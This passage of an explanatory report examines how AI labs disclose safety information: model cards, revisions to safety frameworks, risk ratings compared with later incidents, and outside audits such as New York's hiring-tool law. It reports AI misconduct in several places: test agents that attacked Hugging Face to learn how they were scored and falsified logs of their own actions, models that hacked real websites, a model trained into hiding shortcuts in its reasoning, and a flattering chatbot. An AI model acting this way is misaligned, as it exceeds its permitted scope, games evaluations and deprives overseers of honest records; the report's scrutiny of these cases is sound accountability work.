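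Europe relies more on private reporting. The AI Act's safety duties generally apply to models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, and a code of practice explains how companies can meet them. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have all signed the code's safety chapter, according to METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) explains that signatories must give the EU's AI Office each update of their safety framework. They must also submit periodic reports, which *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) describes as private. As in China, the regulator may therefore know much more about a model than its users do. The Commission can now impose fines of the size shown in the table, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block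 market access, and fine providers 3%* (The Next Web, 2026).

### A deadline on launch day

A lab that publishes its model card on launch day meets California's deadline, but outsiders have no chance to object before the release.

The law defines deployment as making the model available to a third party, so a company can use a new model internally for months without publishing anything about it. This gap is becoming more important because developers increasingly use their most capable models in-house to automate AI research, according to Charnock and colleagues. Large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), part of the nonprofit's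 regular grading of AI companies, records a case in which outside safety tests ended only after broad internal deployment. Charnock and colleagues propose that developers disclose how capable their internally used models are, what staff use them for, which safeguards apply and who is in charge.

Updates raise a similar problem because each large developer's own framework determines when a model has been "substantially modified" and needs a new report. A lab that improves a model every few weeks has to decide each time whether the change requires a new report, and the public sees only the resulting reports.

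No US state had a comprehensive law of this kind before January 2026, so a lab that published a model card after releasing the model had usually broken its own promises rather than a law. It is hard to tell how common late publication was, because the main transparency studies score whether companies disclosed information, not how long after release they did so. California requires labs to disclose a model's release date but not the report's publication date, so anyone measuring the delay has to rely on archived web pages.

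### How much do labs disclose?

The largest study of model cards covers ordinary developers more than the leading labs. Liang and colleagues analysed 32,111 cards on Hugging Face in 2024, and Zhu cites their result as evidence that developers fill in the template unevenly.

For the big companies, the best-known measure is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities have published three times since 2023. Its 100 indicators are yes-or-no questions about disclosure. In the latest edition, 34 cover the resources used to build the model, such as data and computing power, 30 cover the model and its release, and 36 cover its use and effects. The researchers ask each company for a report, score it, and let the company respond. For *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) contacted 23 companies and scored 13.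 The average score was about 41 out of 100, down from 58 the year before.

That fall is partly due to changes to the index. The researchers changed the indicators in 2025 and set a higher standard for several, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's results page. They also added four companies with low scores: DeepSeek (32), Alibaba (26), xAI (14) and Midjourney (14). The nine companies also scored in 2024 averaged about 49 in 2025, so the newcomers account for roughly half of the 17-point drop.

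But some of the decline is real. In 2024 the Israeli company AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training, but in 2025 it did not. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% to 30%. The researchers had to compile the information on six companies themselves, with help from an AI agent that searched for documents they might have missed.

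| Developer | Weights of flagship model | Result in 2025 | Change from 2024 | Who compiled the information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Open | 95 | Rose | The company |
| Anthropic | Closed | Middle group (average 36) | −5 | The researchers |
| Google | Closed | Middle group | −6 | The company |
| OpenAI | Closed | Middle group | −14 | The company |
| Meta | Open | Middle group | −29 | The company |
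| DeepSeek | Open | 32 | New | The researchers |
| Alibaba | Open | 26 | New | The researchers |
| Mistral | Closed | Bottom group (average 15) | −37 | The researchers |
| xAI | Closed | 14 | New | The researchers |

All of these companies have a commercial reason to keep some information secret, but IBM's score of 95 makes it hard to argue that they have to. IBM disclosed six items that no other company did. It sells mainly to businesses, and the index's four business-focused companies were consistently more open than the others. Wan and colleagues suggest that the largest labs want to avoid a very low rank but gain nothing from a high one, which would explain why Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all ranked in the middle.

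Developers that release their models' weights, the numbers that determine a model's behaviour, can still document those models poorly. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, whose models anyone can download, averaged 30. Documentation for open models matters to more people than documentation for closed ones, because other developers build products on open models and inherit their weaknesses. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a separate safety card for open models. The card would record which earlier model a developer started from, which kinds of safety training it applied, whether people or another AI supplied the feedback, and what share of the AI's feedback people verified. A company adapting an open model could then see which safety measures its own training might undo.

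*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), a second study from December 2025, rated xAI far higher than the Stanford index, which gave it 14 points out of 100. The study used a group of language models to score the public documentation of 50 models, at a total cost of less than $3. It gave xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic 80% and most other providers less than 60%.

The two studies measured different things. The Atlas measures how complete the documentation is, and gives 45% of its weight to safety evaluations and critical risks. The index devotes a third of its questions to data, computing power and other inputs, which most labs disclose little about, and its researchers had raised their standards for what counts as useful. A completeness percentage is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what was on the checklist. Even under the Atlas's more lenient scoring, the models lost the most points on deceptive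 behaviour, followed by hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and child safety.

The Atlas also found that inconsistent section names make comparison harder. It counted 947 different names in documents for five leading models and 100 model cards from Hugging Face, with usage information under 97 of them. A reader checking whether two companies ran the same test may have to search all of both documents.

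Automatic scoring is practical for every new card, but labs can also use it to improve their scores. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a volunteer project that collects and standardises test results, expects developers to check their own reports for missing fields before publication. This should reduce accidental omissions, but it could also encourage labs to put a vague sentence in every field.

### Could a reader repeat the tests?

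AI labs' model cards and safety reports are not usually complete and timely. Wan and colleagues found that companies run many tests on their flagship models but often disclose too little about their methods for an outsider to reproduce the results. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its tests. Without that information, readers can't tell whether a model scored well because it can solve the problems or because it had already seen the answers.

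The amount of detail varies widely between companies. The Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) describes one company's system card that devotes 16 pages to biological risks and covers ten kinds of evaluation, including a trial of whether the model helps people acquire bioweapons and a test of whether it can evade the screening of DNA orders. For another company, it records minimal details and no quantitative results on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive (CBRNE) threats. Both companies could tell a regulator that they had assessed the risk, but only the first gave enough detail for a biologist to dispute its assessment.

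Even a detailed card may describe tests that outsiders cannot run. The Future of Life Institute summarises a system card on hacking that names the tools available to the model and reports results on public benchmarks. The card also describes 23 private challenges that the developer designed with the security company Irregular, and simulated networks of 25 to 50 computers built with Carnegie Mellon University. Outsiders could repeat the public benchmarks but not the private challenges. The developer has a good reason not to publish the challenges, because later models could learn the answers. Giving an outside evaluator access to such tests is a better check than writing a longer card.

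A precise number can also mislead. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological abilities, warns about developers that report results only for models with safeguards in place. Suppose a model answers 70% of dangerous questions without safeguards and 2% with them. A card that reports only the 2% is accurate, but readers can't tell from it how many questions the model might answer if someone found a jailbreak, a way of getting round the safeguards. Reporting both figures would let them judge how much depends on the safeguards.

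An outside evaluation gives readers less assurance than it seems to if the lab controls which findings are published. Under the arrangements the Future of Life Institute described in November 2025, OpenAI published excerpts from evaluators' reports and had the final say over what went into its system cards, so readers could not tell whether the excerpts included an evaluator's most worrying finding. By contrast, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR nonpublic information for its *Frontier Risk Report* and let it publish without their approval, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026). The paper recommends that evaluators publish detailed reports at least quarterly, but acknowledges that companies may be less willing to take part if they cannot block adverse findings.

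### Safety frameworks that change without notice

A risk rating in a system card depends on the thresholds in the lab's safety framework. If the framework changes, the same rating can mean something different from one model to the next.

The frameworks themselves are not very specific. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve of them on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. According to the study, low scores may be natural in a young field, and nuclear engineers had decades to work out their methods. But whatever the reason for vague commitments, nobody can tell whether a company has kept them. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had since published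 fuller versions, but that these still sometimes lacked quantitative thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clear rules about who decides.

Zhu traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive versions of the frameworks. The study counts a change as material if it alters a commitment's scope, its trigger, who must act, how strong the obligation is, what the company discloses or what follows from a result. Replacing "must" with "may" would be a material change. Zhu then asked whether someone who read only the company's own account of the revision, such as its changelog or announcement, would learn which commitment had changed and in what direction.

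For 64% of material changes, companies did not explain in their published accounts what had changed or whether the commitment had become weaker or stronger. They did not mention 30% of material changes at all, and for the other 34% they mentioned only the commitment or the general topic. These figures cover only revisions for which the company published some account, so they exclude xAI's four revisions, for which it published none. Anthropic has released a marked-up copy with every revision since version 2.2 of its framework, so readers can see each change in wording but must work out for themselves which ones matter.

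About 75% of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. Companies left 70% of the weakened or removed commitments unidentified, compared with 52% of the strengthened ones. They also changed the text of nine files while keeping the same web address or version label, so two people who cite the same version of a framework may have read different commitments.

The 75% figure calls for some caution. When a commitment became stronger in one respect and weaker in another, Zhu counted it as weakened. A company may also have a sound reason to drop a commitment, for example if a test has become useless. One of Anthropic's Claude models did most of the initial coding, including the coding of Anthropic's own framework. Zhu then individually reviewed 244 of the 710 entries, and no second person coded them independently. Repeated runs of the model agreed closely with each other, but they could all share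 the same error. The finding that weakened commitments are more often hidden is somewhat more reliable, since it held within seven of the eight pairs of versions that Zhu compared.

California requires a large developer that materially modifies its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law does not require a list of the changes, so a company can give general reasons for a revision without identifying any commitments it weakened.

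### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

Few outsiders have checked whether labs follow their frameworks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review, attributes this partly to how new most frameworks are, limited public information and the absence of standardised external audits. One attempt to check led to an early dispute under SB 53.

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model "high" for cybersecurity risk. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's framework requires special safeguards for models with that rating against behaviour such as deception, sabotage of safety research and hiding their abilities. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI did not appear to have these safeguards in place before the release.

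OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework, Fortune reports. OpenAI said the framework required the extra safeguards only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work unsupervised for long periods. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its intent in the model's safety report.

OpenAI published its report on time, and the report contained both the risk rating and the company's interpretation of what that rating required. But because OpenAI published this interpretation along with the model, no one could contest it before the release. If the safeguards had originally applied to every model with high cyber risk, the new condition would have narrowed the commitment rather than explained it, and SB 53 would arguably have required a revised framework with a justification.

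Under the law, a company that makes a false statement about its compliance has a defence if the statement was reasonable and made in good faith, and ambiguous wording would help it make that defence. The law's text provides no such defence for a company that fails to follow its own framework. An unclear framework can still protect the company, because California's Attorney General, the only official who can bring a case, would first have to prove what the company had promised.

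Doubts about OpenAI's reports have also come from inside the company. David Robinson, who led the writing of its safety reports, resigned by early October 2026 and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). OpenAI replied that it is strengthening its controls and slows down when necessary. Robinson's criticism carries some weight because he was in a position to know what OpenAI had left out. But his resignation does not prove that any particular report was wrong, and outsiders would need specific examples to test the criticism.

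### What an informative disclosure looks like

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) gives an unusually specific account of a mistake Google made in training. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of misbehaviour. In one training run, Google accidentally penalised a model's written reasoning with a penalty meant for taking shortcuts, and the model then discussed shortcuts openly 61% less often. A reader who saw only that figure could conclude that the training had made the model more honest.

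But the share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, because the penalty had taught it to be less open about them. Google used this result to explain why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

Google's published version identifies the error and includes both the measurement that made the training look successful and the one that revealed the problem. This gives other developers a reason to check their own training for the same mistake. Google could instead have reported only that it monitors its models' reasoning and takes appropriate steps to discourage undesirable behaviour. That boilerplate would be true of many labs, and no later discovery could contradict it.

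Readers still have to rely on Google's account. Google chose which error to describe, and readers cannot tell how many others it found. An outside researcher could test the general claim by applying a similar penalty to an open-weight model and counting the disclosed and undisclosed shortcuts, but only someone with access to Google's training records could confirm the 11.2% and 36.4% figures.

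## Have labs' published risk ratings matched later incidents?

Outsiders can rarely repeat a lab's safety tests, but they can compare the risk ratings it published with what its models did afterwards. In five prominent cases from 2025 and 2026, later events seldom proved a rating false. More often, the lab had not rated the kind of failure that occurred, or the failure happened in work that its published documents did not cover.

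### How a lab arrives at a rating

A rating starts from a threshold in the lab's safety framework. OpenAI's April 2025 framework, for example, set "high" and "critical" levels for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. Anthropic has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, and *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains the two ways to meet it. One is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is a doubling of the pace at which models improve, so that one year brings as much progress as two did before. The doubling counts only if AI, rather than extra staff or computing power, plausibly accounts for a substantial part of it, and if the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

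Staff then test the model, but the tests measure the threshold only indirectly. In CoBench, one of Anthropic's tests, a model has to find the cause of technical problems that the company's staff once solved. Anthropic thinks that a model able to replace its researchers would score about 85%, but nobody can check this until a model does replace them. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the company's August 2026 report, an unreleased system called Model 2 scored 62.8%, up from 50.3% for Mythos 5.

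Tests also become less useful as models improve. Anthropic was less confident about Model 2 than in earlier risk reports because its most concrete tests no longer detected gains in ability, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The rating then depends more on staff surveys and the opinions of senior researchers.

The people who sign off on a rating work for the lab. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, staff advisers review the evidence and make a recommendation, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the process. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer" have made the final decision. That officer is now Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep the company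 to its public mission, can request an outside review of a risk report, but did not request one for the August report.

Anthropic began publishing these risk reports in February 2026. They cover the company's models together and rate each danger with terms such as "very low" or "low". Mowshowitz doubts that these terms have strict definitions. Without a probability attached to "low", even a later catastrophe might not show that the rating was wrong.

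All of these ratings concern catastrophic abilities, such as helping someone make biological weapons. Incidents in which a chatbot invents a court case or insults a customer therefore don't contradict a low rating.

### Three failures that no rating covered

OpenAI's system card for GPT-4o, from August 2024, rated the model medium risk overall because of its ability to write persuasive political text, and low for cybersecurity, biological threats and autonomy. On 25 April 2025, the company updated the model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users excessively, praising bad ideas and encouraging their anger and doubts. Users posted examples within days, and OpenAI began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

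The system card could hardly have warned of this, since OpenAI wrote it eight months before the update and had not tested for flattery. But OpenAI's own account reflects badly on its review of the update. The new version had passed the usual tests and done well in a small trial with users, so OpenAI launched it even though some expert testers had reported that its behaviour felt slightly off. Afterwards, the company promised to test for flattery and to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release.

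xAI's risk policy of August 2025 dealt with loss of control over AI and with malicious use, chiefly help with weapons and cyberattacks. Its model cards for the Grok 4 family reported on matters such as refusals, dishonesty and knowledge useful to attackers. Around January 2026, users of X, the social network xAI owned, got Grok to edit photographs of real people, mostly women but also some children, so that they appeared undressed or in sexual poses. The people in the photographs, other users and journalists drew attention to it. xAI first restricted image generation on X to paying subscribers, then said it had blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothing.

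None of xAI's statements about weapons turned out to be false, but the company had published no rating for the risk of its product digitally undressing people, which it was doing in public. xAI could easily have foreseen this harm, because apps that do the same thing had existed for years.

The third failure was deliberate misuse. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that hackers it believed were sponsored by the Chinese state had used its programming tool, Claude Code, to carry out much of a spying campaign against companies and government agencies. A few of the intrusions succeeded. Anthropic had itself detected the activity in September. It banned the accounts, notified affected organisations and improved its detection of similar attacks.

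Anthropic had tested the Claude 4 models for hacking ability before their release and published the results, but its policy had no formal threshold for cybersecurity. The company had therefore never committed itself to a rating that the campaign could contradict. The August 2026 risk report still did not list cyberattacks among the main dangers. Mowshowitz understands the argument that a single attack is unlikely to be catastrophic, but finds the omission odd.

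### The break-in at Hugging Face

In February 2026, OpenAI gave GPT-5.3-Codex, the subject of the Midas Project's complaint, a "high" cybersecurity risk rating, acknowledging that its models could carry out dangerous cyberattacks. Five months later, agents running on newer OpenAI models attacked another company over several days.

OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another during a hacking test, some of whose tasks were unintentionally impossible. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents made contact and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, even though they recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test was scored.

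OpenAI's published documents did not cover break-ins during testing. A cybersecurity rating estimates what a model could do and which safeguards it needs, and labs gather evidence for it partly through tests like the one in which this break-in happened. One of the models involved was internal, so no public launch had yet required a report on it. Even a correct "high" rating would not have protected Hugging Face, because its protection depended on the safeguards around the test.

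The break-in surprised OpenAI, according to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026). The company then invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to investigate what the agents had done. They spent six days at OpenAI's premises over three visits and received about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. The transcripts were so long that the researchers had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable. The researchers did not examine earlier incidents in training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own systems or the company's planned remedies.

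OpenAI could redact non-public information from the report, but the researchers said they had noted in the text every redaction that was important to their conclusions. They also admitted that they knew, while drafting and editing, that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators, but they stood by their findings.

One of those findings affects other safety reports too, because labs rely on records of a model's actions when they report that it behaved well in tests. The agents had researched ways to falsify the record of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained some falsification, all of it small-scale.

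On 18 August OpenAI said it would slow model development while it overhauled its research and training systems. Researchers warn in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) that better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). OpenAI's public ratings do not show what it knew about its test environment, but the court may have to consider this if the case reaches a judgment.

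The European Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). Some lawyers argue that a research exemption puts such testing outside EU law. If they are right, a company could comply fully with its European reporting duties without telling regulators anything about the setting in which the break-in happened.

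Anthropic had a similar problem. The events at OpenAI prompted it to review its past tests, and it found 141,006 instances in which a model had unintended access to the internet, including three in which the model hacked real websites. Anthropic had not noticed these hacks before the review. Mowshowitz cites this against one of the risk report's arguments, that Anthropic's monitoring would catch a model that behaved very badly.

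### Just under a factor of two

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report described its models as of 15 July. In the public version, the company wrote that AI had sped up its research significantly, but by less than a factor of 2, which left it below its threshold. METR had access to a more detailed private version, in which, according to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

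METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, just below the threshold of 2. At that pace, a year brings as much progress as 1.97 years did before. The phrase "less than a factor of 2" was true, but it would also have been true of a figure of 1.2. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. Canada's employment insurance model also scored just below a threshold, but the department published the score, so anyone could see how close it was.

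METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not. Anthropic treats the threshold as an early warning of a runaway process in which AI research speeds itself up, with effects equivalent to a thousandfold or greater increase in scale within a year. METR's criticism was therefore that Anthropic had understated how near its models were to that warning threshold.

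METR published a larger study on the same day, 5 November. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said it would not be surprised if the rate were 1.3 or 3 times the old one.

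The benchmark evidence cannot show whether Anthropic was above or below 2. METR's main analysis used an index that combines many tests and gave a figure of 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the same index gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than competitors' models.

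METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, but called this guess substantially uncertain. By that estimate, if the pace has doubled, then without AI's help Anthropic would be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before. AI's share would then meet the policy's criterion, which is only that AI plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling.

Readers have to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said the redacted information was confidential and could help other developers speed up. McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Anthropic's explanation is plausible, but it also means that a lab has more reason to withhold the evidence as it gets closer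 to this threshold.

The assessment had other limits. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. One member of METR's team received a job offer from Anthropic during or before the work and declined it. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's contribution. METR also disclosed that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

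Anthropic's own statements changed within 15 days. On 26 October, in its first prospectus for a planned public share sale, it warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened, and that it "may imminently meet" its threshold. On 10 November it declared that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress.

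A day earlier, Anthropic had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not think the model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. METR (2026) had also judged, in a review before the release, that Mythos 5.2 was unlikely to be able to automate AI research fully. The system card is compatible with the later determination, because the policy counts the threshold as met if Anthropic either observes a doubling or expects one. Relying on expectations is sensible for an early warning, since benchmark results arrive only after the research that produced them. But outsiders cannot check this determination, because Anthropic has not disclosed which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when. Zinner found the determination in the securities filing but no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

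Under the policy, Anthropic aims at this point to log all critical development work, have AI search the logs for suspicious behaviour by people and AI systems, and pursue ambitious security research. In its 10 November filing, the company said it was still evaluating the implications of meeting the threshold.

In February 2026 Anthropic rated the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research as very low. METR (2026) agreed with the rating in May but found Anthropic's evidence for it inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey with coarse answer options, and had counted one missing response as a "no". It had also overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research dangerously before it could fully automate it, which became the central issue in August. METR accepted the rating because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model, and would probably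 have rejected it on the report alone. Comparing ratings with outcomes would therefore give a lab full credit for an accurate rating based on poor reasoning.

METR has sometimes had less access. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it allowed the review to be published without redactions.

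### High ratings without proof of danger

Labs also sometimes take precautions before they have confirmed a risk. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. It had not established that the model had crossed the relevant threshold, but it could no longer rule that out. No public evidence since then has shown whether the safeguards were necessary, and if they stopped someone from building a weapon, that might never become known.

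A precautionary rating protects people only if the safeguards are in place. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap that Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 report. From May 2025 until April 2026, the company's bioweapon filters did not run on the platforms where outside contractors test and rate its models. Roughly 50,000 people had access and produced about 133 million exchanges. The setting that switched off the filters also stopped Anthropic from recording the traffic they would have flagged.

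Anthropic later had its model Claude Sonnet 5 screen everything the contractors had written. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and all but 62 of the other 440 came from exercises in which people deliberately tried to provoke harmful answers. Staff read the 62, along with 30 transcripts from the exercises, and found no clearly concerning misuse. This is good evidence about the flagged conversations but less reassuring about the unflagged ones, which staff did not read.

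The gap led to the clearest admission of a wrong rating. In February 2026, Anthropic rated the risk from its models very low without considering the contractors' platforms. In August, it raised the rating to low. The mistake was in the scope of the assessment, as with ArriveCAN, but here the organisation corrected the result.

Anthropic also raised its August rating for misalignment, the risk that its models will act against their developers' intentions in high-stakes situations, from very low to low. It raised the rating after recent incidents in cybersecurity tests, although it thought its arguments probably still supported "very low". Senior people at the company disagreed about the change. The higher rating was a response to uncertainty, so years without a catastrophe would not show that it was a mistake.

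OpenAI made a similar decision about Astra on 7 August 2026, when it paused parts of the model's development. X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) ran the headline that Astra had crossed the "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, while Axios reported that OpenAI could not rule out critical abilities. The headline implies that OpenAI had found the danger it was testing for. If Axios is right, OpenAI acted without proof, and a later finding that Astra was less capable would not make the pause a mistake.

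Cautious risk ratings deserve some extra credence because a lab can earn revenue sooner if it rates the risk low and releases the model. But claiming that a model is almost too dangerous to release can also work as advertising, particularly when a company is seeking investors.

Labs can also avoid a high rating by changing the threshold. Anthropic's threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" attackers, but now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic reported that its models may give significant help to relevant attackers but do not meet the new threshold. The change makes the new rating hard to compare with older ones, though the narrower wording may describe the worst danger better.

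### Ratings that nothing has contradicted

Most catastrophic-risk ratings have not been followed by a catastrophe. In 2025, for example, Anthropic rated the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 as "very low but not negligible" (METR, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, 2025). No known disaster has contradicted that rating or the February 2026 rating on automated research, which METR's later evidence also supported.

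An absence of disasters is weak evidence that such ratings are accurate. Suppose a lab's "very low" means a 1% chance of catastrophe per model each year. Ten models would then get through a year without a catastrophe about 90% of the time. If the true chance were 10%, they would still do so about 35% of the time. A year without a catastrophe would be only 2.6 times as likely under the lab's estimate as under a risk ten times higher. This calculation treats the models as independent, but models from one lab share training methods and safeguards and may fail together, which would make the evidence even weaker.

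Near misses happen more often than catastrophes, so they are more useful for checking risk ratings. The Hugging Face break-in was not a catastrophe by most definitions, but it provided direct evidence about whether a lab could contain its agents, as did Anthropic's 141,006 instances of unintended internet access.

### What kind of mismatch was each case?

The mismatches fall into four types, although several cases could fit more than one.

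| Type of mismatch | Case | Reason to doubt the label |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong rating | Anthropic's August 2026 statement about the pace of its research | The true figure may have been below 2, as the company wrote |
| Risk not assessed | Grok's sexualised images | xAI did test for other kinds of misuse |
| Risk not assessed | The spying campaign with Claude | Anthropic tested for hacking but had no threshold for it |
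| System changed after assessment | GPT-4o's flattery | OpenAI had no test for flattery, so a new assessment might have missed it too |
| Internal use outside the report | The break-in at Hugging Face | Some of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, not on the unreleased model |

Only one of the five cases is a possible wrong rating, and even that one is doubtful. In three of the five, there was no rating of the relevant danger. These cases are well known because something went wrong, and nobody has compared a full list of labs' ratings with outcomes, so the five cases can't be used to estimate how often the ratings are wrong.

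Companies differ in how much they disclose, which distorts any comparison between them. Two of the five cases involve Anthropic, as do the contractor gap and the unintended internet access. The public learned of the spying campaign, the contractor gap and the internet access because Anthropic disclosed them, and METR could criticise the August report because Anthropic had let it read the private version. A lab that never reviewed its old transcripts, or kept the results to itself, would have fewer publicly known problems.

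## Does requiring an outside audit make filings more reliable?

AI labs and government departments mostly rate their own systems. New York City's Local Law 144 requires outside audits of automated hiring tools, and the EU's Digital Services Act requires them of large online platforms. Under both laws, the filer chooses and pays the auditor. Unlike most self-assessments, the New York audits include a number calculated from records of how a system treated people. But the employer decides whether it needs an audit, and the auditor depends on the employer and its software vendor for the data.

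### The impact ratio

Under the New York law, an employer that uses covered hiring software must have had it audited within the past year, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the most-selected group

If a tool advances 30% of women and 50% of men, the ratio for women is 0.3 ÷ 0.5, or 0.6. US regulators usually treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. An employer with a higher ratio can still lose a discrimination case.

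Some tools score candidates and leave the selection to the employer. For these tools, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median, which can hide a large difference among the top candidates. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 52 men and 48 women score above the median. The women's rate divided by the men's is 0.92. If the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 14 of them are men, the same ratio for interviews is 0.43. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) point out in *Auditing the Audits* that the law requires only the median-based ratio, although employers set their own cut-offs.

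The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.6 and keep using the tool. The law's premise was that job seekers who saw the figures would avoid biased tools, which would give vendors a reason to improve them.

### 18 reports from 391 employers

*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) tested whether job seekers could find the figures. In autumn 2023, the researchers trained 155 Cornell University students to search the websites of 391 employers for up to 30 minutes each. The researchers confirmed 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 (about 5%) had posted a report.

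These figures don't show what share of employers broke the law. An employer with no visible report may use no such software, may have decided that the law doesn't cover its software, may still be looking for an auditor, or may have posted the report where nobody would find it. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that an outsider who finds no report cannot tell whether the employer broke the law. Missing Canadian assessments create the same uncertainty, but in New York, whether the law covers the software depends on how much weight a recruiter gives to its score. Two employers can therefore use the same model when only one needs an audit, and no outsider can observe the difference.

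When the researchers wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law did not apply to them. Two supplied an audit report that the students had missed. Another said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for New York jobs because of the law. One employer in the study had published an audit with a long disclaimer arguing that the law did not cover its tool. Some companies therefore comply without believing they have to, so some of the 18 reports may come from employers with no legal duty to file.

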